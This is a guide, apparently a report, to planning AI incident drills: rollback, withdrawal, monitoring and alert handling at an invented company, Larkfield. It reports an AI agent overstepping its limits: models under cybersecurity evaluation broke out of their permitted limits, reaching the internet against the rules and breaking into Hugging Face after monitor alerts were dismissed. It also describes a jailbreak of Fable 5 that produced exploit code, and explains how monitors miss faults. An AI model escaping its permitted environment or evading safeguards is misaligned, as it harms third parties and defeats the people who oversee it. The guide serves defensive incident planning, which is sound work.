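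A planner who knows that a model failed will naturally choose emails in which people predicted the failure, and so can unintentionally give away the answer. Larkfield can avoid this by including everything the approvers received before a fixed time, or by having somebody who doesn't know the outcome select the material. Files from successful launches also need their complaints left in, or the players will soon work out that a complaint means a bad model.

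Another design mixes sound candidates with harmful ones. The planners might prepare six short files, drawing lots so that each has a one-in-four chance of describing a harmful model. On average, 1.5 of the six will be harmful, but there is about an 18% chance (0.75⁶) that none will be. The players know that every candidate may be sound, so they can't just keep looking until they find a harmful one.

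The share of harmful files in this design is still far higher than in real life. If only 5% of the files were harmful, a session would need 20 files to include an average of one harmful model, which is too many for an afternoon. Planners have to accept some distortion and should tell players that harmful models are rarer at work.

Mixing harmful and sound files also means that caution has a downside. If Larkfield ran the exercise six times, it would use 36 files, about nine of them harmful. A group that held back seven of the nine harmful models and six of the 27 sound ones would be doing fairly well, whereas one that held back all 36 would have caught every harmful model without showing any judgement. Six files from one afternoon are too few to score anybody, but enough to discuss why the group trusted one warning and dismissed another.

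The scenario should also give players reasons to launch. One player might have a conference speech the next day, and another might have promised the new model to a hospital. Players should each write down their decision before the group discusses it, because a junior tester may not want to contradict the chief executive.

The most realistic design is a functional drill in the real approval process. A few senior people add a faulty candidate model to the queue without telling anyone else, so the other staff treat it as an ordinary release. The organisers have to disable the final deployment step, and they should choose a fault that would do little harm if the model were deployed anyway, such as a compliment at the start of every answer. Staff should know that the company runs such drills from time to time, but not when. Otherwise they may reasonably resent being tricked.

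None of these exercises fully reproduces the pressure of a real launch, because players lose nothing by delaying an imaginary model. The unannounced drill comes closest, but it is the hardest to repeat because staff caught out by one drill may suspect every odd candidate model for months, which may not be a bad result.

With any of these designs, the facilitator should collect the players' written reasons before revealing which models were harmful. Once players know the answer, many will believe they had doubts all along.

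## Rolling back or withdrawing a model

Once Larkfield finds that its new medicines model gives wrong doses for small children, it can roll back to an earlier version or withdraw the model from service. A rollback is usually better for users, but it has more steps, and most of them can fail.

### Returning to an earlier version

If version 8 is faulty, Larkfield can roll back to version 7, but version 7 may make the same mistakes, though less often, if both learned from the same bad data. Larkfield should test version 7 on the questions that exposed the fault before returning users to it. It also has to find version 7's files, which somebody may have deleted because old weights take up a lot of storage. CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends keeping secure backups of models and regularly testing whether staff can restore them.

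Larkfield has to restore more than the model weights. Since version 7 left service, the team may have rewritten the system prompt and retuned the safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers. It may also have changed the dose-lookup tool to require a child's weight as well as age. Version 7's lookups would then fail because they omit the child's weight, and the model might answer without the looked-up dose. Restoring only the model weights could therefore make the answers worse than version 8's.

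Larkfield can avoid this by storing one bundle of the weights, prompt, classifier, tool definitions and settings that ran together, then restoring the whole bundle. The restored bundle still needs a short test, because the databases and outside services behind the tools may have changed.

Open conversations are easy to overlook during a rollback. If version 8 told a parent the wrong dose before the rollback, version 7 will receive that answer as part of the conversation and may build on it. CoSAI's containment steps include resetting a model's memory and purging conversation history. Larkfield could save a copy of every conversation that version 8 took part in for the investigation, then close those conversations.

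Next, the company needs servers to run the old model. Ten million requests a day is about 116 a second on average. Suppose the busiest hour brings 230 a second and each server can handle five, so Larkfield needs 46 servers at that hour. It has 50, all running version 8, so it can take only four out of service at a time. If each server needs 30 minutes to load and check version 7, converting all 50 takes 13 rounds, or six and a half hours. At night, with half the peak traffic, 27 servers are free and the job takes two rounds, or one hour, so a drill at 3 a.m. would greatly underestimate the time a rollback takes at peak traffic.

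Keeping version 7 loaded on a second set of servers for a few days after each launch would make the switch much faster, but it would nearly double the number of servers Larkfield needs during those days.

Larkfield can then start moving traffic. It makes sense to send version 7 a small share for a few minutes, in case the restored bundle is broken, and then the rest as fast as capacity allows. Engineers also have to watch the models they didn't mean to touch, because one bad setting can make many models unavailable at once. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) describes how a configuration change on 17 June 2026 made most of the frontier models in its coding assistant unavailable for about 69 minutes. GitHub fixed this by reverting the change.

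Finally, staff should check what users receive by sending questions from outside the company through every route that customers use. A dashboard may show all traffic going to version 7 while some users still get version 8's answers because of a cached response, an overlooked region or a customer's fixed model name. The test questions have to be ones that version 8 usually gets wrong and version 7 gets right, because a model that is wrong once in 2,000 answers will probably pass a hundred ordinary questions.

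### Reissuing an old version under a new number

Larkfield can load any model version on its own servers, but customers who run the model themselves may have an updater that rejects versions older than the one installed.

Refusing older releases protects users from an attacker who can't forge a signature but can send out an old release with a known security hole. The old release has a genuine signature, so it can be detected only by its age. The Update Framework, for example, makes users' software reject signed lists with lower version numbers than those it has already accepted. An updater with such a rule will also reject Larkfield's rollback to version 7.

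Larkfield should publish version 7's weights as version 9, with a new manifest and signature, so that updaters accept them as an ordinary update. Switching off the rule against rollbacks would let this rollback through, but it would let an attacker's through too. If version 8 also fixed a security hole in the surrounding code, version 9 has to keep that fix, so Larkfield must test the old weights with the newer code.

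The release process therefore has to work during the emergency. If approval normally takes a week, or the only person who can sign is away until Monday, hospitals with their own copies will keep version 8 until version 9 is approved and signed. A drill should include making and signing version 9, since an engineer who has practised only on Larkfield's servers will not have dealt with these delays.

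### How much harm gets through

Planners can estimate the value of a faster response by calculating exposure, the number of harmful responses that users receive:

exposure = the sum, over every hour, of requests per hour × share of traffic on the faulty model × share of its responses that are harmful

Suppose one in 2,000 of version 8's responses is harmful. If it handled all 10 million daily requests, it would produce 5,000 harmful responses a day, or about 208 an hour. Larkfield sends it 1% of traffic on the first day, 10% on the second and all traffic from the third.

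Staff detect the fault at hour 60 and take four hours to decide to roll back. The rollback moves traffic at a steady rate over 24 hours, so on average the faulty model still serves half the traffic during that time. The table compares this with a one-hour rollback and with detection at hour 36.

| Harmful responses | Detected at hour 60, 24-hour rollback | Detected at hour 60, one-hour rollback | Detected at hour 36, 24-hour rollback |
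|---|---|---|---|
| Before detection | 3,050 | 3,050 | 300 |
| During the four-hour decision | 833 | 833 | 83 |
| During the rollback | 2,500 | 104 | 250 |
| Total, rounded | 6,380 | 3,990 | 630 |

The one-hour rollback prevents about 2,400 harmful responses. Detecting the fault a day earlier prevents about 5,750, even with the slow rollback, because only a tenth of users have the faulty model at that point. The slow rollback is realistic, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o.

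The last column assumes that somebody freezes the rollout at hour 36. If the decision takes 16 hours instead of four, the total is about 880 with the rollout frozen at 10%. Without the freeze, the model goes to all users at hour 48, while the meeting is still going on, and the total is about 3,880. Freezing a rollout takes nothing away from users who still have the old model, so the on-call engineer should be able to do it without permission.

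Larkfield can also reduce the harmful rate while traffic is moving. If it adds a filter that stops 80% of the wrong doses from the start of the 24-hour rollback, harmful responses in that period fall from 2,500 to 500. The total is then about 4,380, not far above the figure for the one-hour rollback. This is a good reason to write and test such filters before a launch.

Exposure is a crude measure. It counts a slightly wrong dose the same as a fatal one, and Larkfield won't know the true harmful rate during the first hours. It is still useful in an exercise because players who want two more hours to discuss the problem can see that, on these figures, waiting would mean about 417 more harmful responses.

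### Who may take a model offline

CoSAI offers a sample table of who does what in an AI incident. In tables of this kind, the accountable person answers for a decision and the responsible person carries it out. Three of its rows matter most here:

| Activity | Incident commander | AI or machine-learning engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | Accountable | Responsible | Informed | Informed |
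| Take the model offline | Accountable | Responsible | Consulted | Informed |
| Communicate outside the company | Consulted | Informed | Accountable | Responsible |

The incident commander is in charge of the response. Under this table, the commander decides to take the model offline after consulting the lawyers, and an engineer carries out the decision.

This is a reasonable division, but Larkfield would have to fill in some details, and CoSAI tells companies to adapt the table. The table doesn't specify whether the commander may act before reaching a lawyer. Larkfield could let the commander go ahead if no lawyer answers within 15 minutes. It also needs a named deputy for the commander and a second engineer with the right permissions.

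The table has no column for customer support or for a cloud partner such as Amazon. If the lawyers must approve every outside message, support staff may have nothing to tell callers for the first hour after the model is withdrawn. An exercise can test this by having a hospital call support five minutes after the withdrawal.

CoSAI's table also assumes that the company makes the decision. In June 2026, the US government in effect made it for Anthropic.

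### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Amazon researchers then got past Fable's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the Treasury secretary about this and said he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

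On Friday 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Several public records help show how fast this happened. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the order arrived, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) estimates when users lost access. The other records come from IsDown and Pingoru, two services that copy companies' status notices. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) has Anthropic's notice, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) has AWS's. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) and *Netlify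 incident* (2026) cover two companies that offered Fable to their own customers. The table converts the times to US Eastern time, assuming IsDown's are in UTC.

| Eastern time | Event | Time since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received the order | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min |
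| About 10 p.m. | Users had lost access to Fable | About 4 h 40 min |
| 11:04 p.m. | Notion announced that it had disabled Fable | 5 h 43 min |
| 13 June, 4:25 a.m. | Netlify announced that requests to Fable were failing | 11 h 4 min |

Less than five hours is fairly quick for removing a model from several companies' platforms on a Friday evening. It isn't clear from the records how much of that time was spent reading the order and how much switching the model off. If lawyers reviewing the order took up most of it, better software would hardly have helped.

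The dispute had begun earlier in the day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of refusing either to fix the flaw or to pull the model. The withdrawal took about nine hours from the 1 p.m. call.

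### How selective the withdrawal was

Anthropic could remove two models without disrupting the others. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable throughout its Copilot coding assistant and told customers that all other Claude models still worked. AWS told its customers the same thing.

But Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality, so it also cut off Americans whom the order would have let continue. A company can't add a nationality check quickly. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests may come through programming interfaces, internal tools and automated agents as well as from people who log in. Even if Anthropic had known every account holder's nationality, it wouldn't have known who was using a customer's software.

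Approving named organisations was easier. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Larkfield could keep a list of hospitals allowed to continue using a restricted model under supervision, but it has to collect their names and account numbers in advance.

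A developer can restrict a model without withdrawing it. Tech Policy Press (2024) describes measures proposed by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: blocking particular users, limiting how often people may send requests, switching off a feature, forbidding certain uses and, as a last resort, shutting the model down. For Larkfield, refusing all questions about children's doses might be enough. An exercise should make the players name the restrictions their systems can apply, since they may have only an on/off switch.

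Products that used Fable handled its loss in different ways. In one of GitLab's chat products, users who selected Fable got an error and had to choose another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026). GitLab then released a fix that removed Fable from the product. Notion switched its customers' custom agents to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

Automatic replacement keeps a service running, but the customer may never have tested the replacement model on the task it takes over. This is probably acceptable for an agent that tidies meeting notes. A hospital that uses a model to calculate medicine doses would have good reason to prefer an error message to an answer from a model that nobody there has checked.

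### Fable's return, and the argument about risk

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own platforms the next day, 19 days after the suspension. The company promised to restore the model on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that those platforms followed soon afterwards.

Fable returned with a new safety classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and some users soon complained about tighter restrictions. A customer who had tested Fable on 10 June therefore needed to test it again in July, even though the model had the same name.

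Anthropic disputed that Fable had posed the risk the government feared. It tested other models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. The company objected to recalling a widely used product over a narrow bypass and argued that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would essentially halt their new releases.

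If those comparisons are right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this capability from attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic ran the comparisons itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The comparisons also cover only the technique that Amazon reported. Sacks said the government worried that a bypass could give access to the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a bypass that broad, though it had said at launch that somebody probably would eventually.

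An exercise can leave this argument unsettled and give the players an order to withdraw a model they believe is safe, with no evidence attached and a 90-minute deadline. They then have to decide who reads the order, who can carry it out while the lawyers object, and whether foreign employees may still work on the model they are supposed to fix.

### What nobody can recall

Anthropic could withdraw Fable because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have kept using them. Tech Policy Press notes that developers have few or no ways to restrict a model once its weights are public. They can delete the original download, revoke the signing key and publish a warning, but none of this removes private copies or the compressed versions that volunteers make.

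A customer that runs Larkfield's model on its own servers, such as a hospital, is easier to reach because Larkfield knows who it is. Larkfield can ask the hospital to install version 9, and a contract may require the hospital to do so within a day. But someone at the hospital still has to read the message. If the hospital keeps backups, restoring one next year could also bring version 8 back.

A rollback does not undo answers that people have already read. In the slow case, about 6,380 harmful responses have gone out by the end, and Larkfield needs to find the people who received them, which depends on what records it has kept. Anthropic retained Fable's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect misuse, while GitHub offered the other Claude models in Copilot without any such retention. Zero retention is good for privacy, but it leaves a developer with no list of affected users. A 30-day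 limit has a similar effect if the developer discovers the fault on day 40.

Agents, which are models that act through other software, create a further problem because rolling them back doesn't undo their actions. If Larkfield's model can also order medicines from a pharmacy, returning to version 7 doesn't cancel the orders that version 8 placed. Staff can stop orders that are still in a queue and may need to phone the pharmacy about others, but if a child has already taken the medicine, the family needs a doctor.

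To find those orders, Larkfield needs a record of each action and the model version that took it. CoSAI recommends logging the model version, who acted, the session and every tool the agent used. With these logs, an engineer can use the version number to list everything version 8 ordered, so staff don't have to review every order from the period.

The company should also stop agents that are still running. A long task that started on version 8 before the rollback may keep using it for hours, or may have passed instructions to other programs that never check which model is live. Players tend to consider the incident over once new requests go to the older model, so the facilitator can announce a pharmacy order that arrives twenty minutes after the switch.

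### What a drill must measure

CoSAI recommends measuring response times in technical drills. One overall time isn't enough, because Larkfield has to know which delay to fix. It should record separately:

- the time from the first report to freezing the rollout
- the time from the freeze to the decision
- the time from the decision to the last response from the faulty version, on each platform
- the number of requests that failed or became unacceptably slow, including requests to other models
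- the number of harmful responses and agent actions that staff could trace afterwards

Larkfield can simplify the third measurement by using a duplicate system and adding a harmless code word to every answer from the supposedly faulty model. Any answer with the code word sent after the decision counts towards exposure. The test traffic should match the busiest hour of the week, and some of it should come through the cloud partner, whose own staff should take part.

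The company should run the drill again with no earlier version available, so that the engineers have to withdraw the model completely. The organisers check whether customers' software shows a clear message, switches to another model or keeps sending requests that fail. Staff also have to keep a secured copy of the faulty model and its logs, because without them nobody could find out why it gave the wrong doses.

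## Who notices, and how an alert reaches someone who can act

Larkfield times its rollback drill from the first report, but in the slow case, version 8 had already been live for 60 hours by then. Noticing the fault a day earlier would have prevented more harm than a much faster rollback. The company therefore also needs to measure how long it takes to notice a failure and how long an alert takes to reach someone who can act on it.

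### Four delays to measure

| Delay | For the medicines model | Best test |
|---|---|---|
| Event to signal | Version 8 gives its first wrong dose, and some hours later a test or a complaint shows it | Functional drill |
| Signal to human | The complaint sits in a queue until somebody reads it and suspects a fault | Functional drill |
| Human to decision-maker | That person finds whoever can order a rollback, who then decides | Tabletop exercise first, then a drill |
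| Decision to action | Engineers move traffic back to version 7 | Functional drill |

A tabletop exercise is a good way to test the third delay, which consists mostly of phone calls and arguments about authority. It can't measure the first delay, because the facilitator chooses when the signal arrives. It may expose a gap in the second delay, for example if nobody in the room reads the security mailbox at weekends, but measuring that wait requires sending a real message.

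Larkfield could time all four steps in a drill by using a duplicate system to sign a harmless file at 2 a.m. on a Sunday without creating a build record. Suppose the monitor flags the file at 2:05, the on-call engineer opens the alert at 2:20, the head of security orders the signing account closed at 5:20, and the engineer closes it at 5:30. Reaching the head of security and getting a decision took three of the three and a half hours, while a faster monitor would save five minutes at most. The times should come from system logs, since people woken at night are poor judges of how long they took.

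### Signals that somebody else is using the key

The most direct signal is a signature with no matching build record. Larkfield can have a script continuously compare its signing log with the list of approved builds and raise an alert at any mismatch. The script won't detect signatures made elsewhere with a copied key, because they never enter that log.

A monitor can make the same comparison using a transparency log, which is a public record. It should flag any entry that doesn't match an approved release, because the TanStack attack showed that looking for unfamiliar names isn't enough.

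Unexplained notarizations are a third signal. OpenAI reviewed its past notarizations after an incident, and Larkfield could do the same review every day. It would first have to ask Apple whether Larkfield can see software that other people submit under Larkfield's certificate.

Verification failures are easier to misread. Forgeries made with a stolen key usually pass, so a failure more often means that somebody altered a file after signing, that a download was incomplete, or that a server has an old list of trusted keys. After Larkfield has retired a key, however, a new file that fails because it carries that key's signature may be the first evidence that a thief has a copy. The failure has to reach a person, and recording it only in the server's own log doesn't alert anyone.

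The first sign that a signing key has been copied may well be an email from a customer or security researcher. Larkfield can test this route by having an outsider email the address on its website on a Friday evening with the hash of a suspicious installer. A support worker who has never heard of code signing may open the message, and could reasonably reply with instructions for reinstalling the application.

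### Signals that a live model is harmful

Larkfield can repeat its deployment check every hour while the model is live, comparing the served hash with the approved one and raising an alert if they differ. The check can't detect a fault in a model the company approved, or in the software around it.

A canary evaluation covers some of that gap. It sends questions with known answers to the live system throughout the day and raises an alert when the score falls. The questions should go through the same application and cloud platforms that customers use, and they need to include subjects where a mistake would be serious, such as medicine doses for children.

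Changes in how often the model refuses requests or users complain can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. A medicines model that suddenly stops refusing dangerous requests is at least as worrying as one that refuses too much.

Complaints are only useful if Larkfield can match them to a model version. Suppose it normally gets 1,000 complaints a day from 10 million requests. On the first day of the rollout, version 8 handles 1% of the traffic and draws complaints at twice the usual rate. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,010, which nobody would notice, because chance alone moves the daily count by about 32 (the square root of 1,000). If Larkfield counts version 8 separately, it sees 20 complaints where it expected 10, give or take about 3. That is enough to justify freezing the rollout while somebody reads the complaints.

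### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic received many complaints in August 2025 but still took weeks to find out what was wrong. On 5 August, it began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. From 25 August, a bad setting on another group of servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A change on 25 or 26 August exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for a particular chip. The fault sometimes dropped the most likely next word from the model's options.

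A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the first fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. On Amazon Bedrock, that share never exceeded 0.18%. About 30% of people who used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. The complaints had arrived fairly quickly, and most of the delay came before anyone recognised them as signs of a fault.

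The company's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were noisy. A rough calculation shows how a test can miss a fault of this size. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and only 45% on the wrong ones:

- with 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score is 0.992 × 90 + 0.008 × 45 = 89.6%
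- with 16% misrouted, it is 0.84 × 90 + 0.16 × 45 = 82.8%

On a test of 1,000 questions, chance moves the score by about one point, so the first drop, of 0.4 points, would go unnoticed, while the second would be obvious. The accuracy figures are invented, but an average can easily hide a fault that ruins a small share of answers.

Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to keep getting that server. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. A canary evaluation that asks all its questions in one conversation could likewise test a single server all day, so it should start new conversations often.

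The complaints were hard to interpret because three faults produced different symptoms, on different platforms and at different rates. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. I think those controls are worth keeping, but with them in place, developers need another way to reproduce a fault, such as asking the person who complained for permission to read the conversation.

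Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic had no clear way to link reports to its recent changes and didn't immediately connect the two. An exercise can reproduce this by giving players a graph of complaints and a list of the forty changes, mostly routine, that their company made that week. The players have to choose which change to reverse first, and someone has to say whether the company could produce such a list during a real incident.

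The all-clear can also come too soon, and customers who read it may stop reporting the problem. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, reported that the company saw no ongoing issues. The routing fix did not finish rolling out to the company's own platform until four days later.

### The same difficulty in later cases

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems. Even so, it had similar trouble in the spring of 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. Three changes to Claude Code and related products made the answers worse:

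| Change | Introduced | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Again the reports looked like normal variation at first, and neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use reproduced the faults. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the second fault harder to reproduce. The third change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

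These faults were in the products, not in the API that other companies use to reach the model, so a canary evaluation that called the model directly would have missed them. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build, an improvement Larkfield could easily make at once.

OpenAI made the same change while investigating its coding tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that complaints had been rising since mid-September 2025, although neither the team's own use nor its main product figures showed a problem. The team improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that produced the answer, and began sorting more than 100 reports a day. It found no single large cause. Older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than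 0.25% of sessions.

The team may have missed a separate fault. A developer's account with a nearly identical title, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, dates it to a release of 1 October 2025. The developer reported the fault to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, with a cause and a way to reproduce it, and says it was fixed the next day. If this one person's account is right, the fault went 99 days without a usable signal and was fixed about a day after one arrived. OpenAI's October tests had covered every version of the tool from 0.40 onwards, including 0.43, the first one affected.

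A company can also make user complaints harder to interpret by limiting its model's answers without telling anyone. When users accused Anthropic in November 2026 of training Claude to sabotage their work, the company denied it and suggested that the model was sometimes following its own rules too strictly. But according to iXBT's *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), it also admitted that for the first two days after Fable 5's launch in June it had limited certain requests about AI development without telling users, affecting about 0.03% of traffic. Users who know that a developer has done this can't easily tell a fault from a hidden restriction, and neither can support staff who haven't been told about the limits. Larkfield should show a message whenever it limits an answer on purpose, and should give its support staff a list of the limits.

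Anthropic asked people who complained for their session identifiers, which let it investigate individual cases. Larkfield's first reply to any complaint about a strange answer is a good place to ask for them too.

### The alert of 27 June

In OpenAI's case, by contrast, a monitoring tool raised an alert and people investigated it, but the activity continued. In July 2026, models that the company was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had a chance to intervene two weeks before the break-in.

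On 27 June, the tool flagged suspicious activity in OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to one of the cybersecurity evaluations, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. A second alert on 5 July led OpenAI to take a compromised internal system offline, but evaluations of this kind resumed on 7 July. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

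On 27 June the signal reached a human, and the failure came at the next stage. The report doesn't give the reasons for the advice, how long the staff spent on it or whom they consulted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff determined that the evaluation could continue, but OpenAI's own word is "advised", which leaves open who decided. An after-action report should state clearly who made the decision.

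The evaluation's purpose helps explain the advice. A test of hacking skills is supposed to look like hacking, so "it's only the evaluation" was a natural explanation. The important question was whether the activity was staying where it should, and that explanation didn't answer it, even though it was correct about the source.

Another team had seen some relevant behaviour around 26 May, including internet access that the rules didn't allow. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' behaviour in early July. It doesn't say whether the on-call staff knew about the May observation. People who each had only part of the evidence might have thought it unimportant.

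To test whether a company connects related warnings, an exercise can give them to different players. On Monday, a tester at Larkfield gets a note that the medicines model answered a question its filter should have blocked. On Thursday, the on-call engineer gets an alert about an unexpected change to the filter's settings. Neither player knows what the other has, and the facilitator waits to see whether the company's process brings the two warnings together. If it doesn't, the players can discuss where the tester's note should have gone.

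OpenAI now aims to have its monitors notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. The people paged can end an experiment, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who may pause, isolate and restart systems.

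The pause rule is the most valuable of these changes because uncertainty now leads to a pause instead of permission to continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. But people had already received the June alert two weeks before the break-in, so another alert would have helped only if they had responded differently.

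The rule also depends on what counts as a false alarm. Someone who traced the June activity to an authorised evaluation could have closed the alert as explained. Larkfield's version should therefore require anyone closing an alert to state what caused it and how they know the activity stayed within its permitted limits.

### False alarms

On-call staff dismiss alerts because most alerts are false, and a short calculation shows how lopsided the numbers can be. Suppose Larkfield's systems make 50,000 signatures a year, counting test builds, and five of them are unauthorised. The monitor flags four of those five. Build records sometimes arrive late, so it also flags 1% of the legitimate signatures:

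- 5 unauthorised signatures produce 4 alerts
- 49,995 legitimate signatures produce about 500 alerts

Only 4 of the 504 alerts, or 0.8%, are real. The monitor wrongly flags just 1% of legitimate signatures, but there are nearly 10,000 legitimate signatures for every unauthorised one. An engineer who closed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time, and might go three months before missing a real one.

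Larkfield can still review every alert. At 20 minutes each, 504 alerts take 168 hours a year, about four working weeks. But it can't wake the head of security ten times a week, so the on-call engineer should first check whether the missing build record has turned up. If that settles nine alerts in ten within half an hour, about 50 a year, or roughly one a week, remain. Pausing new signatures for an hour for each of those would be irritating but tolerable, and existing customers wouldn't notice.

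Fixing the late build records would help more. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the monitor would produce about 50 false alerts a year alongside the four real ones, so about one alert in 14 would be real. Engineers are much more likely to read these alerts carefully. Larkfield could also wait for a second signal, such as a customer's complaint, before waking anybody, but a careful intruder might never trigger one.

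If an exercise has only one alert, players can guess that it is real, just as they can guess the right answer when every model in an exercise is harmful. The organisers should mix the real alert with harmless ones, preferably copied from last month's log. These could include a late build record, an engineer testing a new laptop or a customer reporting a damaged download. The organisers should also sometimes run a round with no real alert.

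The data collector should count needless escalations as well as missed ones. Facilitators may want to put the real alert near the end, after the players have closed seven or eight routine alerts and started to hurry.

Even this won't reproduce the boredom of a real shift. Larkfield can get closer by sending a test alert through the live system once a month, at an hour only the organisers know, and timing how long it takes someone to open it. Twelve more alerts a year would add little to the 500 its staff already receive.

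## A worked exercise: a stolen key and a harmful model together

Someone who can sign as Larkfield can sign a model as easily as an application, so the company could face a stolen key and a harmful model at once. The usual remedies are to revoke the key and roll back the model, but each can interfere with the other. This three-hour exercise is built around that problem. Larkfield, its staff and all its figures are invented, and nobody has run the exercise.

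### The company and its players

For this exercise, Larkfield signs all current releases of its desktop assistant and its medicines model with one key, kept in a file on a signing server. A certification authority has issued a certificate for the key. Customers' computers check the authority's list of revoked certificates, as do Larkfield's serving machines, which run the model. A serving machine verifies the signature whenever it loads a model, but never while the model is running.

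Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that works this way for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. It checks a model before the program that uses it starts, and blocks the program if the check fails. The tool was still at an early stage, and such checks seem to be uncommon. The summary of a conference talk, DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026), claims that people almost never sign and verify AI models. A developer whose machines don't check signatures would have to change the scenario, because revoking the key wouldn't block the developer's rollback or stop a forged model from loading.

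There are eight players. Each gets a card with something the others don't know.

| Player | What the card contains |
|---|---|
| Incident lead | You run the response, but the plan doesn't state whether you may order revocation. |
| Release manager | You can look up the build record for any file if you have its hash. |
| Key custodian | The log lists only what the signing server signed. A copy of the key used elsewhere would leave no entry. |
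| Model evaluation lead | You have test results for versions 9 and 11 of the medicines model, and for nothing newer. |
| Serving engineer | Serving machines consult the authority's revocation list whenever they load a model. |
| Lawyer | Hospital contracts require notice within 24 hours of confirming a safety fault. |
| Communications lead | The website tells customers with any problem to install the latest version. |
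| Executive | You can stop any release. Wait outside until somebody asks for you by name. |

The timetable comes from a template by CISA (2024): a 20-minute briefing, an hour of discussion, a 20-minute break, another hour of discussion, and a 20-minute review. If Larkfield starts at 9:00, the exercise ends at noon. Each hour of discussion has room for three 20-minute injects. Twenty minutes is tight for eight players, so the facilitator should ask for a decision 15 minutes into each inject. The scenario runs in real time and doesn't stop for the break.

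At the briefing, everyone learns that version 11 of the medicines model is live and has caused no trouble since Larkfield signed it three weeks ago. The serving engineer also learns that traffic will rise from 150 requests a second at 10:00 to 190 at 11:00 and 230 at noon. Each machine handles five a second, so Larkfield needs 30 machines, then 38, then 46. Starting a machine takes an hour, nearly all of it spent fetching the model's files, and the signature check comes last.

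### 9:20: the key may be exposed

The key custodian learns that an outsider may have been able to use the signing key for the past nine days. Nobody knows whether the outsider signed anything. The facilitator doesn't explain how the outsider might have got the key, since none of the decisions depends on it.

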